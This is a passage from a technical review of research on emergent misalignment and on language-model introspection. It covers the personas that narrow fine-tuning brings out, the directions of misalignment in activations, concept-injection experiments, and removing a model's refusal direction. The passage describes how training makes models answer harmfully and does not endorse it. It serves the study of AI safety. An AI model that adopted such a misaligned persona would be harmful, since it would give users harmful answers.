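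If such documents had created the persona, fine-tuning on them might bring it out again. Vetter and colleagues turned them into question-and-answer pairs, keeping the human-written content as the answer. Fine-tuning on these pairs did not reliably cause misalignment. The highest rate of misaligned answers was 4.6%, in Gemma 3, where 32% of the answers were incoherent. But when Gemma 3 was fine-tuned on new pairs that GPT-4o-mini wrote based on the same documents, the rate reached 10.4%, with fewer than 10% incoherent answers. Pairs based on random documents gave only 4.0%, so the content of the documents mattered as well as the form.

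Fine-tuning on the raw documents strengthened the intended feature in 21 of 23 cases, but it mostly made the models write like web pages. Making a persona more active is apparently not enough if the model no longer answers as an assistant. Vetter and colleagues suggest that harmful fine-tuning attaches an existing persona to the assistant role. That attachment could count as new composition, but the steering results suggest much of the connection already exists, because adding the feature makes the assistant itself give harmful answers. Training may only need to make the feature active in ordinary conversations.

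### One persona or many?

A shared persona should behave similarly whichever narrow dataset brought it out. Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) challenge this in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*. They used the original model's activations to measure how far 822 user prompts were from the fine-tuning data, then scored the fine-tuned model's answers for harmfulness. Across 12 combinations of model and dataset, prompts closer to the fine-tuning data got more harmful answers, with an average rank correlation of −0.73 between distance and harm. They calculated this from averages over groups of up to 20 prompts, using the best layer for each model, so it overstates how well distance predicts the harmfulness of a single answer.

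When Li and colleagues prompted models to be evil instead of fine-tuning them, the models showed no consistent relationship with distance. Narrow fine-tuning therefore does not act like an evil system prompt that applies equally everywhere. But it could bring out a persona more strongly in some contexts than in others, in which case w in the mixture formula would depend on the prompt.

The comparison of misalignment directions is harder to reconcile with a single persona. In Olmo-3.1-32B, the directions from training on medical and financial advice had a cosine of 0.77, while those from medical advice and insecure code had a cosine of −0.04. Removing the medical model's own direction reduced its misalignment from 4.5% to 1.3%, but removing the insecure-code direction raised it to 15.3%.

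Nadaf found that three misaligned models had changed in nearly the same direction, but all three were trained on bad advice. Narrow training also leaves unusually strong traces in activations, which may make such agreement easier to find. The results are compatible if advice datasets bring out the same persona and code training works partly through something else. Wang and colleagues likewise found that insecure code produced the most distinctive pattern of persona features in GPT-4o, although it also activated the toxic persona feature.

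In *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods*, Askin, Ustaomeroglu and colleagues (2026) trained models on harmful responses for one combination of subject and task, such as medical tutoring, and tested them on others. Misalignment spread more readily to new subjects than to new tasks, such as summarising or critique.

They also reproduced the spread in a small transformer that they had pretrained on artificial sequences. Each task had two valid, harmless answers. They trained the model to give the first answer everywhere, then to give the second for one subject and task. It began to give the second answer elsewhere too, especially after training on tasks it had learned well. The spread therefore does not require anything like an evil character. The model may still have learned a general switch between the two kinds of answer, perhaps during the stage that taught it to prefer the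 first kind everywhere.

### Damage to the range of personas

Costa and Vicente (2026), in *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment*, argue that narrow fine-tuning also damages the model's ability to represent different characters. They asked four models 30 questions about morality while the models played each of 100 characters, such as a Himalayan tour guide, and repeated every question ten times.

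After training on insecure code, all four models gave more extreme answers. GPT-4o chose the lowest or highest rating 73% of the time, compared with 19% before fine-tuning and 48% after training on secure code. A measure of how consistently the same character answered fell by 75% on average after training on insecure code and by 60% after training on secure code, so most of that loss came from fine-tuning in general. The models showed no clear loss of general knowledge.

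When the original models played a toxic character, they gave care and fairness low ratings, but the models fine-tuned on insecure code still rated both highly. This counts against the idea that fine-tuning simply selects such a character, at least when the model answers a questionnaire.

To look for the damage internally, Costa and Vicente recorded the activations of Qwen3-235B as it read descriptions of 1,000 characters. They measured how many directions the differences between characters effectively occupied,

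PR = (Σλᵢ)² / Σλᵢ²,

where λᵢ is the variance along direction i. If ten directions carry equal variance, PR is 10, and it falls towards 1 as one direction comes to dominate. At the last layer, PR was 10.5% lower after training on insecure code, about seven percentage points more than the drop after training on secure code. Averaged over all layers, the extra drop was only half a percentage point, and there was one training run per dataset. The evidence for internal damage is therefore weaker than the evidence from the questionnaires.

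Shifting every character in the same direction would leave PR unchanged, so this damage is different from just switching on a toxic persona, though both could happen in the same model. As a test, Costa and Vicente propose fine-tuning a model on harmful data while penalising any change in how it plays other characters. If the assistant still became misaligned, the damage would not be necessary for misalignment.

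## Is the ability to report internal states dormant or newly trained?

Language models often describe their own thoughts and confidence. They learned from text in which people do the same, so a convincing description may be unrelated to what is happening inside the model. To check the description, a researcher has to know the model's internal state, and the surest way to know that state is to set it by steering.

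### The concept-injection test

Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, calls this method concept injection. To get a vector for a word such as "dust", Lindsey records the model's activations on the prompt "Tell me about dust" and subtracts its average activations for other words. Lindsey then tells the model that a researcher can inject "thoughts" into its activations and will do so in half of the trials, and asks whether it detects one and what the thought is about. In an injection trial, Lindsey adds the vector at one layer from just before the question until the end of the answer.

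A trial counts as a success if the model reports an injected thought before correctly naming the concept. If it mentioned the concept first, it could infer the injection from its own words. With injection at the best layer and strength, Claude Opus 4.1 succeeded in about 20% of trials, and it reported no injected thoughts in 100 trials without an injection. The same vectors did not make it say yes to unrelated questions whose answer is no. The base models that Lindsey tested often claimed to detect injected thoughts when there were none, and their successes never outnumbered these false positives.

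Detecting that a concept was injected is a different task from naming it. Adding a "bread" vector near the output can make a model write "bread" directly. To answer yes when asked whether a concept was injected, the model has to detect that something is unusual and use that to answer a question about itself. Most of the later work therefore concentrates on detection.

### Detection appears with preference training

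Macar, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, injected 500 concepts into Gemma3-27B and had another model judge the responses. The post-trained version detected 38% of injections and gave no false positives. Its detection rate was zero for 63 concepts and at least 90% for 55. At all but the highest injection strength, the base model claimed to detect a thought in 39.5% to 41.7% of trials with an injection, compared with 42.3% of trials without one.

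The base model says yes too readily, but that alone can't explain its failure. Signal detection theory separates readiness to say yes from sensitivity, which it measures as

d′ = z(detection rate) − z(false-positive rate),

where z converts a rate into standard deviations on a bell curve. Suppose the post-trained model's true false-positive rate is 0.1%. Its d′ is then about 2.8. A base model with the same sensitivity and a false-positive rate of 42.3% would detect over 99% of injections, not 40%. The scoring may account for part of the gap, because the judge counted incoherent answers as failures to detect, and a strong injection can make an answer incoherent.

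To find when detection appears in training, Macar and colleagues tested OLMo-3.1-32B after each stage. The base and SFT versions had many false positives and could not distinguish injection trials from the others. The DPO version was the first to detect injections with almost no false positives. They then fine-tuned the SFT version using LoRA and 5,000 pairs of responses from OLMo's public DPO data. The table shows the detection rate minus the false-positive rate.

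| Model | Difference (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Official SFT version | −11.5 |
| Official DPO version | +9.8 |
| SFT version, then DPO on 5,000 pairs | +14.4 |
| The same, with preferred and rejected responses swapped at random | +0.6 |
| The same, with every pair reversed | −21.8 |
| SFT version, then more SFT on the preferred responses | −13.5 |
| Base model, then DPO on 5,000 pairs | +8.4 |

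The contrast between a better and a worse response therefore seems to matter more than the text itself. Another contrastive loss worked as well as DPO. The subject of the data hardly mattered, since training on any one of eight domains, such as code, produced some discrimination.

None of these examples involved an injected vector, so DPO brought out detection without training for it directly, much as ordinary assistant examples brought out caving. This suggests that the model already had much of what detection requires. SFT may fail because it never trains a model to avoid a plausible but worse answer, such as an unfounded yes. But the recipe isn't the full explanation, since on the Gemma base model it gave a difference of at most 4.6 points, compared with 38.2 for the official post-trained version.

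### Evidence features and gate features

Macar and colleagues traced detection in Gemma with transcoders, sparse networks that reproduce an MLP's output through features a person can often interpret. They found two groups of features that work in sequence.

The gate features, mostly in layers 45 to 61 of 62, promote the answer "No". The most important one normally responds to text that leads up to an emphatic "no". It is active when there is no injection and becomes less active as the injection gets stronger, whether the experimenter adds the vector or subtracts it. The evidence features are in earlier layers, just after the injection, and become more active as it gets stronger. Some are specific to a subject, such as a geology feature that responds to "granite", and others respond to many concepts. Together they suppress the gate features, which weakens the default "No". (In the toy example,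 these gate features would correspond to the competing logit c, not to the gate g.)

Macar and colleagues lowered detection from 39.5% to 10.1% by resetting up to 200 gate features to the values they have without an injection. Copying the features' values from injection trials into trials without an injection produced detection claims in up to 25.1% of cases. The evidence is spread across many more features, and they had to reset about 441,000 evidence features to lower detection from 38.6% to 13.8%.

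Naming the concept depends less on the gate features. When Macar and colleagues started the model's answer with a claim to have detected a thought, the model named the right concept 58% of the time, and 46% of the time after they reset the gate features.

In the base model, the main gate feature responded much more weakly to injections, and another in layer 50 did not show the pattern. No single layer's MLP or attention output had a meaningful effect on detection. Macar and colleagues conclude that the circuit is absent from the base model and that post-training develops it.

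This evidence is weaker than it looks, because ablation has little to disrupt in a model that can't tell the two kinds of trial apart. The transcoders also came from the post-trained model, so they could miss a gate that the base model computes along a different direction. Copying the layer-45 MLP's weights from the post-trained model into the base model would test the claim more directly. If the base model then detected injections, its earlier layers must already supply usable evidence of them.

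### Base models can say where a change occurred

Base models are better at detecting disturbances to their activations when they don't have to decide whether one happened. Fornasiere, Bronzi and colleagues (2026), in *Language models recognize dropout and Gaussian noise applied to their activations*, showed models two sentences, disturbed the activations on one and asked which it was. The OLMo-3.1-32B base model was right more often than chance, and every later version was right over 95% of the time. The models still answered ordinary questions about the two sentences correctly, so they weren't simply favouring the disturbed one.

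In Fornasiere and colleagues' yes-or-no test on a single sentence, DPO made OLMo less likely to say yes but did not lower its sensitivity to the noise. For this kind of noise, DPO seems to have changed how much evidence the model needs before it says yes, without creating that evidence. The result doesn't contradict the Gemma experiments, since noise in every layer may be easier to detect than a single concept vector.

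In *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection*, Rubin, Timmel and colleagues (2026) tracked the ability to report internal states through the pretraining of OLMo 3 32B. They added a vector to one of nine sentences and compared the model's answer with a linear probe's answer from the model's activations.

| Stage | Probe | Model's own answer |
|---|---|---|
| Random weights | 37.2% | – |
| After 8.4 billion tokens | 98.3% | 11.1% (chance) |
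| Released base model | 99.1% | 89.6% |

The probe beats chance even on random weights because attention still carries traces of the altered sentence to later tokens. So the information comes partly from the architecture, and pretraining gives the model a way to use it. The 89.6% accuracy depends on injecting the vector right after the first layer at four times the typical activation size, which is close to scrambling the words. When Rubin and colleagues injected it at layer 6, accuracy fell to 37.7%.

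The question in both experiments is which sentence was altered, which implies that one was. Rubin and colleagues also counted only the nine sentence numbers as answers. In the other experiment, the post-trained OLMo could answer "neither", and did so when the disturbance was weak. Since the base model can already locate a disturbance, post-training may add less than a whole detection circuit. The base model seems to lack a reliable way to turn evidence of a disturbance into a "yes" or "no". Adding that link would be new composition, although nobody has shown that locating a disturbance and reporting whether one occurred use the same evidence.

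### What refusal training holds back

The post-trained model detects far fewer injections than it could. Macar and colleagues suspected that learning to refuse requests also teaches a model to deny having thoughts. They removed the direction that mediates refusal from Gemma's activations and injected concepts at half the usual strength. Detection rose from 10.8% to 63.8%, and false positives rose from 0% to 7.3%. The model both detected and named the concept in 24.1% of trials, up from 4.6%. Removing the refusal direction also helped four other models, though less, while removing a random direction generally did not help.

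We would expect these numbers if the only change was that the model needed less evidence to say yes. If its original false-positive rate was 0.1%, its d′ at this strength was about 1.85. Lowering its threshold until it detected 63.8% of injections would then produce false positives in about 7% of trials without an injection. On that assumption, weakening refusal let the model report injections it already registered, without making it more sensitive to them.

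If DPO created the ability, then much of it is still dormant in the finished model. As in the wrapper experiments, one part of training seems to suppress what another part built or preserved.

Macar and colleagues got a larger effect by training a single bias vector, a fixed vector added to the MLP output at layer 29. They trained it on 400 concepts, with short target answers that either named the injected concept or denied an injection. On 100 other concepts, the vector raised the detection rate by 74.7 points and the rate of both detecting and naming the concept by 54.7 points, still without false positives.

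### An ability revealed, or a more assertive style?

Like the shift adapters, the vector is the same for every input, so it carries no information about whether an injection has taken place. If it only pushed the model towards "yes", it should also have caused false positives.

But the vector also changes the model's style. Part of it promotes the word "YES" in the layers soon after it enters, and it shortened the model's answers to questions about introspection. With the vector, the main gate feature was suppressed and features in the last few layers mattered more, so the model may reach its answer by a partly different route. Because the vector was trained, it could also have helped to build that route.

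The vector does not seem to have improved the model's self-knowledge in general, since the model did worse with it on two of the related tests. When a hint had changed the model's answer to a general-knowledge question, the model admitted this in its reasoning 21.5% of the time with the vector, compared with 37.5% without it. It also recognised only 16% of the responses that someone else had written in its name, compared with 36% without the vector.

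The vector therefore reveals an ability to detect injections and makes the model more assertive about everything it reports. Macar and colleagues reach a similar view, but they trained the vector only on the post-trained model, so their results don't show what pretraining provides. If a vector trained the same way on the base model gave high detection without false positives, the ability would have been dormant since pretraining.

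### A signal that fades before the output

A prompt can also bring out detection without any training. In *Latent Introspection*, Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues (2026) injected concept vectors into Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct only while it processed the first turn of a conversation. They removed the vectors before asking about the injection in the second turn, so the model could detect it only from activations stored during the first.

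When asked directly, the model denied any injection. The probability of "yes" was 0.2% without an injection and 0.3% with one. When the prompt also included a document arguing that language models can introspect, these probabilities rose to 0.8% and 39.9%, respectively.

Pearson-Vogel and colleagues looked for the signal inside the model with the logit lens, which converts the residual stream at an intermediate layer into token probabilities as if that layer were the last. The difference between trials with and without an injection appeared around layer 48 of 64. It was largest around layers 58 to 62, where the probability of "yes" approached 100% after an injection with the helpful document. The difference then fell sharply in the last two or three layers. Post-training may have caused this drop by training the model to deny introspection, but pretraining could have done so too, and no test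 of the base model separates the two explanations.

The conference abstract of *Latent Introspection* attributes the improvement to accurate information about introspection. The full results make this doubtful. Asking vaguely whether some concept seemed "particularly salient" gave 68% accuracy without any document, averaged over trials with and without an injection. Adding meaningless filler text raised this to 84%, while the direct question with the helpful document gave only 70%. In Llama-3.3-70B, the document lowered accuracy from 75% to 38%. vgel, Vaněk and colleagues also note in a blog post on the study, *Latent Introspection (and other open-source introspection papers)*, that text can help without being true.

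The vague question is also easier to answer without introspection, because an injected concept is more prominent. Injections barely changed answers to clear-cut factual questions. But they shifted answers to questions that people often get wrong, such as whether snakes have eyelids, by up to 26 points. Under some prompts, these answers shifted more than answers to the questions about introspection.

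The model could also pick out several of the concepts from a shuffled list of nine, which random noise could not explain. With the best prompt, its choices at layer 62 carried 1.66 of a possible 3.17 bits of information about the injected concept. It was almost always right about "programming" and never right about "cats" or "bread". Pearson-Vogel and colleagues acknowledge that this may show only that traces of the injected concept persist, not that the model recognises them as injected.

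### Noticing an injection or noticing something odd

A model could pass the injection test by detecting that its state is unusual, without detecting the cause. In *Can LLMs Introspect?*, Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026) added trials in which the prompt told the model that it was obsessed with a concept, but its activations were left unchanged. Llama-3.1-70B and Qwen-3-32B often reported an injection in these trials too. Even when the possible answers included manipulation through the prompt, the models could not reliably distinguish it from an injection. The ability that post-training activated or created may therefore be general anomaly detection, which the model uses when asked about its thoughts.

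Zou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *A Mechanistic Study of Language Model Introspection*, found that models process whether a concept was injected separately from where it was injected. They injected a concept at one of ten words, or nowhere, and asked three small post-trained models to give the position or answer "none". For concepts chosen because the models could locate them more easily, the models gave the right position 44% to 66% of the time.

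In each model, a set of 32 attention heads in the middle layers affected whether the model gave a position at all, and one or two heads in a later layer affected which position it gave. Zou and colleagues combined the middle heads' outputs from a run with an injection at one word with the later heads' outputs from a run with an injection at another. The models usually gave the position from the later heads' run. But when the middle heads were reset to their values without an injection, the models tended to answer "none", even though the later heads still carried the position.

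Macar and colleagues found no single attention head that mattered for detection in Gemma. The two results are compatible, because Zou and colleagues changed 32 heads together and used a task that requires moving information about position. The setup Zou and colleagues used could also test what post-training adds. If base models already have the later heads but not the earlier set, that would explain why they can locate a disturbance but fail to report whether there was one.

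### Confidence and delegation

Uncertainty is a more natural internal state to report than an injected one, because it arises without intervention. If a model assigns probabilities pᵢ to the options of a multiple-choice question, a common measure of its uncertainty is the entropy −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ. Four equally likely options give 2 bits. If one option has 70% and the others 10% each, the entropy is 1.36 bits. A model that can accurately report its uncertainty should state lower confidence in the first case.

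*Fine-Tuning Enhances Latent Metacognitive Capability in Language Models* (ICML 2026) tests this in Llama-3.1-8B with two tasks. In the first, the model states its confidence, which the researchers compare with its uncertainty when it simply answers the question. In the second, the Delegate Game, the model decides whether to answer or defer.

The pretrained model's stated confidence already matched its uncertainty better than chance, and instruction tuning and then LoRA training each improved the match. Training on the Delegate Game also improved stated confidence, although its only labels were "answer" and "delegate". Those labels could not teach the model how to express a degree of confidence, so the improvement suggests that stating confidence and deciding whether to delegate draw on the same signal.

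The activations behind the confidence reports came to contain more information about the model's uncertainty. Interventions on the relevant directions changed the reports but had little effect on the accuracy of the answers. The paper concludes that training routes an existing signal into reports and decisions.

However, a model could also judge its confidence from the question alone, since some questions look hard to anyone. Singh and colleagues found a similar problem in other tests of self-knowledge, where a simple classifier that saw only the input words could predict labels derived from a model's hidden states at least as well as the model itself. *Evidence for Limited Metacognition in LLMs* (2025) describes the Delegate Game as a way to discourage such guessing. After adjusting for surface cues, it finds that in most cases the models' decisions to delegate followed their uncertainty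 more closely than their stated confidence did.

The confidence results show more clearly than the injection experiments that the ability was present before fine-tuning, because the pretrained model could already make some use of its uncertainty. That existing use also makes them weaker evidence that the ability was dormant. They resemble the box-tracking results in Llama-7B, where fine-tuning strengthened an ability the model already had.
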